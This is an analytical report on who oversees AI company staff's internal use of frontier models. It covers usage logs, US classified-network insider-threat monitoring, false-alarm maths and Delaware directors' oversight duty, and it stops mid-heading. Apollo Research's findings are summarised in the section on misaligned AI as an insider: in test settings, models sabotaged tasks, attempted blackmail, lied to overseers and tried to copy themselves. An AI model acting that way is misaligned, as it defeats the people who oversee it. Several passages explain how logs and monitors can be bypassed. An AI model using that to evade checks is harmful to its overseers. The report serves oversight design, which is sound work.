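# Who checks how AI company staff use frontier models: boards, auditors, regulators and courts

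## Records of internal model use and who could review them

Frontier AI companies are the few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The public uses these models through products such as chatbots, coding assistants and services that other firms' software calls. The companies also use the models themselves, often months before the public does and in versions that no customer gets. Internal use means any use of a frontier model by the company that built it, before a public release or apart from one. It includes work done by agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) and by the staff who start them.

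Software can log all of this. If an employee, or the head of the company, used a powerful model to cause harm, the log might be the only evidence. It protects the public only if someone independent of the user reads it and has the power to act on it. Laws, court doctrines, audit standards and voluntary agreements vary widely in how far they provide for such a reader. For each, it matters who reviews the record, who can compel the review, and whether the review covers the company's own executives.

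### Internal use and why outsiders do not see it

Researchers usually call this practice internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. Among the few publicly known examples the paper collects, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it and kept Voice Engine, a speech model, internal for more than a year. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues), Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack skills, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Internal use is also no longer confined to researchers. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* reports that nearly 98 percent of OpenAI staff use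 Codex, the company's coding agent, up from roughly 40 percent in August 2025, but notes that all the figures come from OpenAI, which sells Codex.

The model a company uses internally can differ from its public version in safeguards and access. Before a public release, the company trains the model to refuse harmful requests, adds filters and sets rules of use. Internally, it often keeps a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, partly because some work requires one. A researcher measuring how much a model knows about pathogens, for example, needs a model that will answer. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that the company controls the environment and knows its users, who are employees, so it accepts more risk in return for better performance. Commercial incentives also favor weaker internal safeguards. A harmful answer to a customer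 damages a company's reputation, while one to an engineer may never become public. Since safeguards also often make a model less capable, Stix and colleagues expect some pressure to weaken the internal ones, though they call this speculative because outsiders can see so little of what companies run.

Customers reach the model through a metered interface with narrow permissions. An employee with the right permissions can rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour), connect the model to the company's private code, have it launch training runs, or let one AI system call on others. Kwon and Casper observe that such an employee could direct an internal system toward a harmful goal, either deliberately or accidentally through a badly written prompt.

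Outsiders can learn about a public product without its maker's help, because users complain about it, academics test it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. None of this happens with a model that only staff can use, and regulators cannot find out independently that it exists, what it can do or what people use it for. Kwon and Casper compare this with two older industries. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. In AI, most obligations have begun when a model is released. Kwon and Casper describe the result as circular, since a regulator needs information to justify oversight and needs oversight to get the information.

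Laws such as California's SB 53 have begun to close the gap by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. But the companies write these summaries themselves, and the summaries are not records of how staff used the models. There is also little agreement on what developers should disclose. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) try to answer that question.

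### What a usage record has to contain

A usage record is a stored entry showing who used which model, when, with what access, what they asked, and what the model returned. Leaving out any of these details makes the record fail in a particular way.

A record of internal model use has to name the person who used the model. Shared accounts hide the user, and so do agents whose entries cannot be traced to the person who started them. A name alone is often not enough. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought on how a small group could use AI to seize power, recommends that companies log patterns of activity together with the user's role and duties. A request to find the weak points in a network is routine from a security engineer but strange from someone in the finance department. The record also has to include the model's version, its system prompt and whether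 it could refuse, because putting a question to the public chatbot is different from putting it to a helpful-only model. It has to list the tools, data and computing power the user had, and ideally who granted access to them. It also has to contain the full text of the prompts and responses, because a list of times and accounts would show that a manager opened a session three hundred times but not why.

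Even a well-designed log entry doesn't help when a session isn't logged. An employee who can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it on a machine that keeps no log. Forethought therefore suggests letting staff reach models without guardrails only through an interface that logs and monitors use, or only with several people's permission, or not training such models at all. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, is a gap in this plan because technical staff do it constantly in their research, and any round could produce a model that departs from the company's rules. Forethought says this problem needs more research.

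If the person who administers the log can edit it, reviewers can trust the log only as much as they trust that person. Cryptographic signatures help by letting a later reader detect an altered message. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, reports that the company now signs all its internal token traffic (the stream of text fragments going into and out of its models) and that the signatures have already caught one rare and harmless fault. Signatures alone do not reveal that somebody has removed a message. Detecting that requires numbering or linking the entries in a chain, or keeping a second copy where the administrator cannot reach it.

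### Recording, reviewing, reporting and acting

In conversation, "monitoring" can mean recording, reviewing, reporting or acting. Recording means automatically storing entries about model use. Reviewing means that a person, or software that passes its findings to a person, examines those entries to detect misuse. Reporting means telling someone with authority over the user, inside or outside the company. Acting is what that someone then does, such as withdrawing access, dismissing the user, opening an investigation or going to court. A company can do any one of these well and still fail at the next, so a statement that it "logs internal use" is evidence only of recording.

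There are too many records for people to review unaided. If 5,000 employees each send a model 50 requests in a working day, that makes 250,000 entries, not counting anything agents do on their own. At one minute each, reading them would take about 520 full-time reviewers. Software therefore has to make the first pass, which gives considerable power to whoever writes its rules, including the power to leave out certain accounts. Reading entries one at a time also misses some misuse, which Forethought notes can differ in degree from legal activity, such as lobbying, and become visible only as a pattern over many sessions.

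If the head of security reports to the chief executive, a finding about the chief executive goes to the chief executive. Companies also have to decide how much to tell people outside. In their guide to writing company risk reports on internal use, Maheshwari and colleagues recommend including indicators of insider threat, but sending them mainly to regulators in confidence and leaving them out of the public summary. That seems sensible, since publishing how a company monitors its staff would help anyone trying to evade the monitoring. But it also means the public has to rely on the regulator to read the report.

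A log read a month later can support a dismissal or a prosecution, but it cannot stop a theft. For this reason, Steven Adler's *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* (2025) distinguishes a minimum version of monitoring from a stronger one. The minimum is to log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs and follow up whatever looks concerning. The stronger version, which Adler thinks companies will probably need in the near future, is to run all internal use inside a control system that can intervene during the session.

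### The concern about insiders

An insider is anyone with legitimate access to a company's systems, including executives and administrators as well as junior staff. Stix and colleagues note that a rogue employee could, for example, misuse the internal model directly, exploit its successors for private ends, or tamper with training data so that a hidden loyalty passes from one generation of models to the next. They leave these cases out of their analysis, which covers loss of control over AI and the unnoticed accumulation of power.

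Forethought is more worried about the company's leaders. It argues that as models become more dangerous, companies will restrict them, first by withholding them from the public and later by limiting what employees may use. Those restrictions may not bind a chief executive, who could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access on the grounds that monitoring slows him down or creates legal liability. His staff would find it hard to refuse. If AI systems then take over the researchers' work, the colleagues who might have noticed will be gone too. A few leaders, conceivably one, would then have capabilities that nobody else has and perhaps nobody else knows about. Forethought fears that these leaders could use them to take over a state.

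The argument depends most on its last step, the coup, which is also the furthest from present experience. Forethought says that all its risk factors depend on AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, when the report came out. Models have improved a great deal since, but a reader who doubts the coup can still accept the earlier steps. Those need only a company whose boss can have an exception made for himself, which is a familiar corporate problem that doesn't depend on superhuman AI.

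One objection to any remedy is that a leader powerful enough to be dangerous is powerful enough to switch off the safeguards. Forethought concedes that this could happen but offers two replies. The first is that some safeguards are hard to remove alone because other powerful people benefit from them and would resist. The second is that many people who would never plan an abuse might still drift into one if they had the opportunity, so removing the opportunity would stop them even if it would not stop a determined plotter. The second reply seems to me hard to dispute because its claim is modest, and it is also more useful for logging. Where a log with an independent reader is already the rule, an executive who wants privacy has to order an exception, and somebody has to carry out the order.

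Adler, who worked at OpenAI before writing his post, supports logging for a different reason, which is that he worries mainly about the AI. Companies use unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse the results of safety tests, so a deceptive model could weaken the systems meant to contain it. He writes that a carmaker can drive a faulty prototype around its own campus without endangering anyone outside, whereas an AI company is closer to a laboratory handling new pathogens. He wants monitoring even at companies that fully trust their employees. Companies can accept this proposal more easily because they can adopt it without accusing anyone, but software built to detect a scheming model may miss an employee's misuse when the model does exactly as the employee asks.

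Adler had only public statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to go on, and they left him worried that internal use was largely unmonitored. He advised assuming that a company lacks visibility into its own use unless it specifically says otherwise. That assumption relies on what companies haven't said, and a company may well monitor its staff without announcing it. Stix and colleagues, also writing in 2025, found no public evidence in either direction on how closely companies scrutinise their internal systems. Still, it seems right to put the burden of proof on the companies, because only they can supply the evidence.

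At least one company, Anthropic, has since said more. As of 19 October 2026, its listed goals included an "eyes on everything" state for its internal AI development, with a target date of 1 January 2027. The company wants comprehensive, centralised records of all its critical AI development activities, and wants AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. The goal covers both recording and review, and its inclusion of human insiders goes beyond Adler's main worry. However, it is still a goal, and it covers critical development work, so an executive's private session on another subject might fall outside it. The public text does not name an outside reader for the records. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, receive the unredacted roadmap, but this contains the plan for keeping records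 rather than the records themselves.

### Who could read the record

Seven kinds of reader are possible, and they differ mostly in whom they answer to.

- A security team sits closest to the log and can read it daily, but it usually answers to management.
- Internal audit, where a company has it, is a team that tests controls and reports to the board, so it can in principle examine management's own use.
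- A board committee can question the chief executive and recommend his removal, though it generally sees what others choose to bring it.
- An outside auditor can check whether the controls on the log exist and work, within limits set by the contract or standard that governs the job.
- A regulator can demand information and impose penalties as far as a statute allows, provided that it knows what to ask for.
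- A court can order a company to keep and hand over records once somebody has brought a case.
- A whistleblower needs no formal right to review anything, only knowledge of what happened and a safe place to take it.

Stix and colleagues propose two new bodies inside the company, a board to oversee decisions on internal deployment and a team to enforce the rules of use through technical monitoring and human review. Forethought wants employees, government officials, legislators, independent auditors and others to know who uses AI systems and for what, so that more people can notice a risk and intervene.

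### A hypothetical test case

In an invented case, the chief executive of an AI company with 5,000 staff has an administrator give him a model that does not refuse requests. For six weeks he uses it to plan how to pressure the officials who regulate the company. The system logs every session, but the administrator can delete entries and nobody is assigned to read the log.

In the story, ordinary use of a model that companies already have would be enough to compile files on officials, draft messages to their superiors and rank the officials by how easily they might give in. Removing the model's refusals takes away the only control that works without a human present. Of the four steps, the company has managed only recording, and the recording lasts only as long as the administrator leaves it alone. He is the only other person who knows about the access, but he may not know what it is for, and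 he works for the man he would have to report.

A reviewer who did open the log would find the chief executive's use harder to judge than most employees'. An engineer's requests can be compared with the engineer's duties, but a chief executive's duties cover almost everything, including dealings with regulators. Companies lobby officials lawfully every day, and a single session might look like preparation for a meeting. To tell persuasion from intimidation, the reviewer would have to read the full text from all six weeks and see whether the plans relied on arguments about policy or on an official's debts, family and career. The chief executive could also say that he was testing the model, and only the same text could show whether that was true.

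We can test any law, doctrine or standard by asking whether it would have revealed those six weeks while the entries still existed, who would have learned of them, and whether that person could have acted against the chief executive's wishes.

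## User monitoring on US classified networks and the sorting of its alerts

US government employees who use classified computer networks are monitored more closely than almost any other office workers. Their agencies must be able to record what they type and what appears on their screens, and must have people to review the records for signs of misuse. No law requires AI companies to monitor their staff's use of models in nearly this much detail. The government's experience is therefore the best available evidence of what thorough recording achieves and how much depends on the people who receive the findings.

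### The order, the standards and the directive

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, passed hundreds of thousands of classified documents to WikiLeaks. President Obama responded with *Executive Order 13587* (2011), on the security of classified networks. It requires the head of every agency that operates or uses such a network to appoint a senior official to oversee its security, run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, report each year on how well the agency complies, and give independent assessors the information and access they need. The order covers all users of classified networks, including contractors, and makes no exception for senior officials.

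Obama also set up an Insider Threat Task Force under the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, and gave it a year to write minimum standards binding on the executive branch. He sent these to the agencies with the White House's *Memorandum on the National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012). The 26 standards cover the senior official, the programme's staff, training for the workforce, access to information held elsewhere in the agency, the monitoring of networks, and the analysis of the information gathered. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2017) explains how to meet the standards and gives agencies a lot of choice in how they do so. For example, an agency can satisfy the standard on analysis with a working group whose members bring paper files to a meeting.

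Each agency must have the technical means to monitor user activity on all its classified networks. The Committee on National Security Systems, the interagency body that sets security rules for classified and military systems, defined this monitoring in its directive 504 of February 2014. The definition is the ability to observe and record what an individual does, "at any time, on any device" with access to government information, in order to detect insider threats and support authorised investigations. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the same definition in its glossary entry *user activity monitoring*, taken from a 2022 edition of the committee's own list of terms.

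The National Insider Threat Task Force's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM*, a bulletin for agencies, lists five capabilities that an agency needs. Keystroke monitoring records what the user types. Application content capture covers the full text of emails and chats and any data that the user imports or exports. Screen capture keeps an image of what the user saw. File shadowing tracks a document even after somebody renames or moves it. The fifth capability is attributing everything the agency collects to a specific person. The guide has a different fifth item, the ability to set triggers, which are rules that raise an alert when a user does something suspicious. A working programme needs both attribution and triggers.

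In the guide, the National Insider Threat Task Force also warns agencies not to mistake ordinary audit logs for user activity monitoring. Audit logs list events such as logons, deleted files, printing, changes to a user's privileges and attempts to switch off the log itself, but they leave out the content that user activity monitoring captures.

The directive's five capabilities would provide most of what a good usage record needs, but the directive predates AI agents. It covers what people do on their devices, while an agent may run for hours on a server after the employee who started it has left work. A company that adopted the government's rules would also have to keep records where the model runs, including details of the model.

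These rules apply to private companies only as contractors. A firm whose staff hold security clearances must run its own insider threat programme for its classified work, and an AI company that sells to the military could easily be one. But the duty does not cover a chief executive's session with a helpful-only model on the company's own network.

### Who reads the data and who checks the readers

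Agencies usually collect the data in a "hub", an office whose analysts also receive personnel files, security records and reports from counterintelligence staff. The analysts write the triggers, examine the alerts and decide which to pursue. If an alert looks serious, they open a preliminary inquiry or pass the alert to trained investigators. Section 811 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 1995 requires agencies to tell the FBI immediately of any sign that classified information may have gone to a foreign power without authorization.

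The guide emphasises the weakness in the hypothetical test case, which is that an administrator has power over the log. It advises agencies to monitor administrators more closely than other users, because they have access to so much, and to keep the details of the monitoring plan from the technical staff who install the software. Some programmes store the data on a separate network and run independently of the agency's IT department. A company that did the same would not have to trust the administrator who set up the chief executive's access, because someone else would hold a copy of the log.

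The analysts also need checking, since they can read their colleagues' messages. The task force recommends, but does not require, that supervisors, peers or outside staff review the analysts' work, and several programmes do this. The standards do require oversight reviews by officials the agency head designates, often from the office of the general counsel or the inspector general. The task force also makes its own assessments, and by 2017 it had assessed the progress of more than 85 departments and agencies. It reports to a committee of senior officials from across the executive branch. However, Obama's order does not let the task force examine an agency's systems without first consulting the agency's head, and it gives nobody a right to enforce its terms against the government in court.

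Inspectors general are more independent than anyone the agency head picks for a review. They investigate misconduct within an agency and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head, and members of Congress can press them for answers. But presidents can dismiss them, as President Trump did with about seventeen in one night in January 2025. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, used to choose its inspector general, but Congress has since given that choice to the president, subject to the Senate's consent.

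### Twelve cases of misuse at the NSA

In August 2013, after press reports that NSA staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems, Senator Charles Grassley wrote to its inspector general, George Ellard, to ask for details (letter published in the River Cities' Reader). Ellard replied on 11 September, describing twelve substantiated cases of intentional misuse since the start of 2003 (NSA Office of the Inspector General, 2013). The cases came to light in several ways, and most of the people involved had looked up lovers, spouses or former partners.

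| How the misuse came to light | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own account or a polygraph (lie-detector) test | 5 | A man admitted in 2011 that he had searched for his girlfriend's number in 2004 |
| An audit of searches | 4 | A service member looked up a former girlfriend's email addresses, and auditors found the searches four days later |
| A colleague's report | 1 | A man had listened to the calls of foreign women from about 1998 to 2003 |
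| The agency's compliance office | 1 | A man had repeatedly searched for his girlfriend's number in 2005 and 2006 |
| Not stated | 1 | A man or woman had targeted three foreign nationals between 2001 and 2003 |

Audits caught four of the cases, all in the year the misuse happened, while the people responsible were still there to face a penalty or lose their access. Some of the admissions came years after the misuse. The longest-running case came to light because one of the people the employee was listening to became suspicious. She told another government employee, who reported it.

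Audits found at most six of the twelve cases in the letter, counting the compliance office's case and the unexplained one. The true detection rate must be lower, because the count leaves out cases that nobody discovered. All twelve happened before the minimum standards of 2012, so they reflect the NSA's older checks on searches, not the full monitoring that agencies later had to adopt.

Seven of the twelve employees resigned or retired before the agency could discipline them. The Associated Press' *NSA watchdog details surveillance misuse* (2013) overstates this as "nearly every case". The inspector general's letter lists six referrals to the Justice Department and no prosecutions. In two other cases, the agency could not tell from its records whether it had made a referral.

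Ellard described the people only as civilian employees or members of the military, so it is unclear from these cases whether anyone senior was ever caught or even checked. The agency's investigators had known about most of the cases for years, but the public learned the details only after a senator asked about them and Ellard replied, two weeks after that reply.

### Jack Teixeira and the warnings that stayed in his unit

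Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, worked for an intelligence wing at a base on Cape Cod. In April 2023 the FBI arrested him for sharing top-secret information, some of it about the war in Ukraine, with a group on the chat service Discord. He pleaded guilty, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to fifteen years in prison.

The government had records of Teixeira's activity that later helped to convict him, but nobody had used them to stop him. In the affidavit supporting his arrest, an FBI agent cited one agency's logs showing that he had opened a leaked document in February 2023, and another's showing that he had searched classified reports for the word "leak" on the day the press broke the story.

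Members of Teixeira's unit knew he was seeking out intelligence and failed to take proper action, according to the Air Force's summary of its inspector general's findings, quoted in Stars and Stripes (2023). The investigators found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was passing it on. WBUR's *Air Force disciplines 15 in connection to Teixeira case* (2023) reports that the inspector general concluded that several officials had intentionally failed to do what the rules required. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, some of whom lost their commands. Some of those who kept quiet had feared that security officials would overreact, and the inspector general thought that a report from any of them would probably have ended the leaks months earlier.

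The minimum standards already told agencies to set written thresholds for referring such concerns to the insider threat programme, but people chose not to use the channel. They wanted to spare a junior airman who had no power over them. Employees who noticed something odd about their own chief executive would have far stronger reasons to say nothing, so a company that relies on colleagues to speak up also needs a safe channel for whistleblowers.

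### How software picks out unusual behaviour

Confessions and brave colleagues are an unreliable way to find misuse, so the more advanced programmes add behavioural analytics, which is software that learns what users normally do and flags departures from it. The normal pattern is a baseline. If an engineer sends a model 40 requests on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10 (a measure of how much the number usually varies), then a day with 90 requests is five standard deviations above the baseline. The software can use that figure as an anomaly score:

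anomaly score = (today's value − the usual value) ÷ the standard deviation

Real systems combine many such measures, including working hours, the files a person opens, the tools they use and the amount of data they export. When the combined score passes a threshold, the software raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent people.

A baseline drawn from a person's own past activity does not help with new users, such as the service member at the NSA who looked up his former girlfriend on his first day with access. It also treats past behaviour as normal even if it was improper. Programmes therefore compare people with others who do the same job. If one of thirty recruiters begins to download security research, this stands out from what the other 29 do, even if the recruiter has no history.

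A company has only one chief executive, however. Its other executives have different duties, and his own history will be full of irregular hours and sudden interest in new subjects. Statistical methods work best on people in narrow jobs that many others also hold, usually junior staff. In the test case, a chief executive who asked a model about officials for six weeks might well score lower than an engineer working late before a product launch.

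Even a very high score is not evidence of misuse, since the engineer with 90 requests may have changed teams or have a deadline. Alert triage separates such cases from those that need a human investigation. An analyst checks the alert against other information, and the National Insider Threat Task Force notes that basic facts from the personnel office, such as a new job title, often settle the matter. The analyst then closes the alert, asks for more information or opens an inquiry, and should record the decision. The guide advises training analysts about unconscious bias and setting deadlines so that suspicions do not stay open indefinitely.

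The guide also tells agencies to reassure their staff that the programmes monitor anomalous behaviour and do not target individuals, which is only half true. The software may start with behaviour, but the directive requires every record to be linked to a named person, and an alert puts that person, who may be innocent, under suspicion.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the AI company in the test case has 5,000 staff, five of whom are misusing their access. The software flags 90 percent of the people who misuse access and 1 percent of those who do not. On average it will flag 4.5 of the five and about 50 of the other 4,995, so only about 8 percent of its alerts will be true.

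In general, if *r* is the share of staff who misuse access, *d* the share of them that the software detects, and *f* the share of innocent staff that it flags by mistake, then

share of alerts that are true = (*r* × *d*) ÷ (*r* × *d* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

In the example, *r* is 0.001, *d* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.01. The result depends heavily on how rare misuse is and on the false alarm rate, and hardly at all on the detection rate.

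| Staff misusing access, of 5,000 | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 1% | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| 5 | 90% | 0.1% | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |
| 5 | 90% | 0.01% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 90% |
| 50 | 90% | 1% | 45 | 50 | 48% |

Stefan Axelsson, a computer scientist, applied this reasoning to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the accuracy of the detector and forget how rare the event is. Axelsson imagined a network that produces a million audit records a day, about 20 of them from an attack. Even if a detector caught all 20 and flagged only one in 100,000 harmless records, about a third of its alarms would be false. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits how useful such a system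 can be.

A 1 percent false-alarm rate means little unless the company specifies what it is counting. If the software wrongly flags 1 percent of 5,000 innocent staff over a whole year, one analyst can handle the 50 false alerts. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of them each day, the 50 daily alerts, at an hour each, would occupy six or seven analysts full time. If it flags 1 percent of the 250,000 requests those staff might send in a day, it produces about 2,500 alerts a day.

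Monitoring is still useful, because following up alerts finds a misuser about once in every twelve attempts, compared with once in a thousand when employees are picked at random. But an alert can't be treated as proof, and analysts who have closed eleven harmless ones in a row may be careless with the twelfth. An executive who wants to be left alone can also truthfully point out that most alerts are false.

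### Tests on simulated data and the use of language models

Outsiders cannot check how often agencies' alerts are right because the agencies keep their monitoring plans secret. Researchers outside government have few confirmed cases, and organisations rarely share their staff's records. Most therefore test their methods on simulated logs from the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) describes these logs, which contain the logons, emails, file copies and web visits of invented employees, a few of whom follow scripts of misuse.

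Some results look close to the example above. Le, Zincir-Heywood and Heywood (2020), in *Analyzing Data Granularity Levels for Insider Threat Detection Using Machine Learning*, reported detecting up to 85 percent of malicious insiders with a false-positive rate of 0.78 percent. In a company with 5,000 staff and five misusers, those rates would give about four true alerts and 39 false ones, so roughly one alert in ten would be true. Tuor and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams*, used software that learned without labelled examples of misuse. Their best model gave malicious events an anomaly score at about the 95th or 96th percentile on average, so some 4 or 5 percent of ordinary activity looked more suspicious than the typical misuse. With thousands of staff, that is still far too much for a person to read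 every day.

The simulated CERT data have serious limits. One popular version includes 70 malicious insiders among 1,000 employees, while a later one has five among 4,000. If a detector caught 90 percent of the insiders and wrongly flagged 1 percent of other employees, 87 percent of its alerts would be correct on the earlier version but only 10 percent on the later one. A good score on the earlier version is therefore weak evidence that a detector would work well at a company where misuse is rare. The invented staff also behave more regularly than real people. *Chimera* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used language models to simulate more varied office life, and found that detection methods with near-perfect scores on the CERT data did noticeably worse. The CERT logs also predate chatbots at work, so they contain no prompts to an AI model.

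Language models could help sort alerts, because they can read the text of a session, while a statistical system only counts sessions. In March 2025 Microsoft announced an AI agent that triages insider-risk alerts in Purview, its data-protection product. Anthropic plans a similar AI search of its own development records.

If a language model sorted the 54.5 alerts in the example, keeping 90 percent of the true ones and dismissing 90 percent of the false ones, human analysts would receive about four true alerts and five false ones. The share of true alerts would rise from 8 to 45 percent, but the two stages together would now miss almost one misuser in five. The 90 percent figures are assumptions. As of 2026 there is little public evidence on how well language models sort real insider alerts, and much of it comes from simulated logs or from companies that sell the products. The calculation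 also assumes that the language model's mistakes are unrelated to those of the first system, which is doubtful if both look at the same records.

A company that uses a model to sort alerts should have people reread a random sample of those it dismisses, because otherwise its wrong dismissals will probably go unnoticed. Whoever writes the model's instructions also affects which alerts it dismisses. If the instructions describe dealings with regulators as a normal part of the chief executive's job, a model that applies them correctly will dismiss the sessions that matter.

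### Misaligned AI as an insider

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum from Apollo Research, proposes extending this monitoring from people to AI models. A misaligned model pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Apollo, which tests models for deception, points out that US officials define an insider by authorised access and actions that could damage national security, whether or not the person means harm. AI models now have that access. The military runs them on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users.

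Apollo acknowledges that the evidence on harmful action is weaker. In research environments built to provoke bad behaviour, models have sabotaged tasks, attempted blackmail, lied to their overseers and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Apollo says these results do not show that models will act this way in normal use, though it thinks they justify preparation. It recommends testing models adversarially in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously with the ability to block an action, and adding controls that limit the damage if testing and monitoring both fail.

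Apollo argues that existing programmes leave a gap because most of their definitions refer to "a person" or "personnel". The gap may be narrower in recording activity. In its 2017 guide, the National Insider Threat Task Force defined a user as an individual or a system process acting on an individual's behalf, which seems to include an AI agent. But the programmes lack a way to investigate and respond to an agent once an alert comes in.

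Apollo also calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, which goes too far. Much of what restrains human insiders, such as the fear of prison or of losing a career, has no obvious counterpart for a model. On the other hand, an agency can test a model with thousands of simulated temptations before giving it access, which it cannot do with a new employee. Alerts also follow a different pattern, because copies of one model share the same training. Five bad employees among 5,000 are five separate problems, but 5,000 copies of a model may all misbehave in the same circumstances, so misuse could be absent for months and then suddenly common.

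The proposal has an awkward consequence for the oversight of executives. Apollo lists whistleblowing, in which a model reports information without telling its developer or user, among the misaligned behaviours that could amount to a leak. That is reasonable for classified material. But if the model in the test case had alerted a regulator to the chief executive's plans, a programme built on this list would treat the model as the insider threat and the chief executive as the wronged party.

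### An alert about the person in charge

Obama's order covers all users of classified networks, so agency heads are subject to monitoring too. The senior official who runs an agency's insider threat programme has direct access to the head, which the standards treat as a strength, and it usually is. But the head also appoints that official, approves the programme's policy, decides its budget and designates the people who review it. This is a problem when an alert concerns the head, because everyone in the reporting chain works for that person.

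The government has ways around this. A suspected leak to a foreign power must go to the FBI whoever is responsible, and an inspector general can investigate and inform Congress. But these routes depend on somebody inside deciding to use them. In December 1996, as John Deutch was leaving his post as director of the CIA, agency staff found classified files on computers at his home that were not cleared to hold them. Deutch no longer had any power over the agency's senior officials, but the CIA's inspector general later concluded that their actions had delayed a prompt and thorough investigation by its security staff. The Justice Department did not receive the case until more than a year after the files were found.

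A powerful user can also turn monitoring against the people who report him. Obama's order bars insider threat programmes from trying to detect or deter disclosures that whistleblower laws protect, and the task force warns its analysts against using inquiries to retaliate. A private company that copied only the technical part of the government's system would collect keystrokes and screen captures without these limits.

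If the company in the test case had adopted the whole system, it would have had a full record of who did what during the six weeks, stored where the administrator could not reach it, and analysts to read it. The text of the sessions might have triggered an alert, as might the administrator's decision to give someone a model that does not refuse. The analysts would have reported it to the head of security, who would have told the chief executive. He could have closed the matter himself or ordered his own account exempted, a form of management override. The company would have had no equivalent of an inspector general who could take the finding to Congress. The nearest thing would have been its board of directors, if someone had been willing to tell them.

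## Delaware directors' duty to oversee, applied to insider misuse of models

Unlike a security analyst, a board of directors can dismiss the chief executive. The law of the state where the company is incorporated determines whether directors must also find out how the chief executive uses its models. Most of the leading American developers are Delaware corporations, including OpenAI's operating company, Anthropic and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. SpaceX, whose AI arm makes the Grok models, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

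Delaware directors owe their company a duty of care, which means paying proper attention, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the company's interests ahead of their own. The duty to oversee the company, known as the Caremark duty after the case that established it, grew out of these two duties. Shareholders enforce it through a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any money goes to the company. Normally the board decides whether the company sues anyone, so the shareholders must either ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile because the directors could not judge the matter impartially. Most oversight suits fail at this stage, before anyone questions a witness.

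### From "espionage" to a reporting system

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that directors of the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers, whose employees had broken antitrust law, had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage" without cause for suspicion. Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery read that ruling narrowly in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Caremark, a health-care company with about 7,000 employees, had paid roughly $250 million over allegations that it rewarded doctors for referring patients to it. Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an information and reporting system that they consider adequate, so that news of lawbreaking reaches them in the ordinary course of business.

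Allen, who was approving a settlement, thought the claims against Caremark's directors were extremely weak. The company had internal auditors, an ethics manual and a confidential hotline, and lawyers had advised the board that the company's contracts were legal. He called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on, and said that only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight would show the lack of good faith that liability requires. He left the level of detail in the reports to the directors' business judgment, and accepted that senior officers might still mislead them. A board could therefore choose reports that give monthly totals of model use without naming anyone, and it might not be liable if its chief executive lied to it.

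Ten years later, the Delaware Supreme Court's *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) adopted Allen's approach as a two-prong test. Directors can be liable if they utterly failed to put any reporting system or controls in place, or if they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it and so kept themselves from learning of problems. Lawyers call the warnings that such directors ignore "red flags". Under either prong, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty.

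The court treated such a failure as a breach of the duty of loyalty rather than the duty of care. A Delaware company's charter can spare directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Shareholders seeking damages from directors must therefore prove something close to deliberate neglect.

The defendants in *Stone* were directors of AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties, mainly because its employees had failed to report suspicious transactions. The bank had a compliance officer for the reporting rules, a department of nineteen people under him, and a board committee that reviewed the programme every quarter. The controls failed, and news of the problem never reached the directors. The shareholders conceded that there had been no red flags, and the court refused to infer bad faith from the bad outcome.

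### Mission-critical risks

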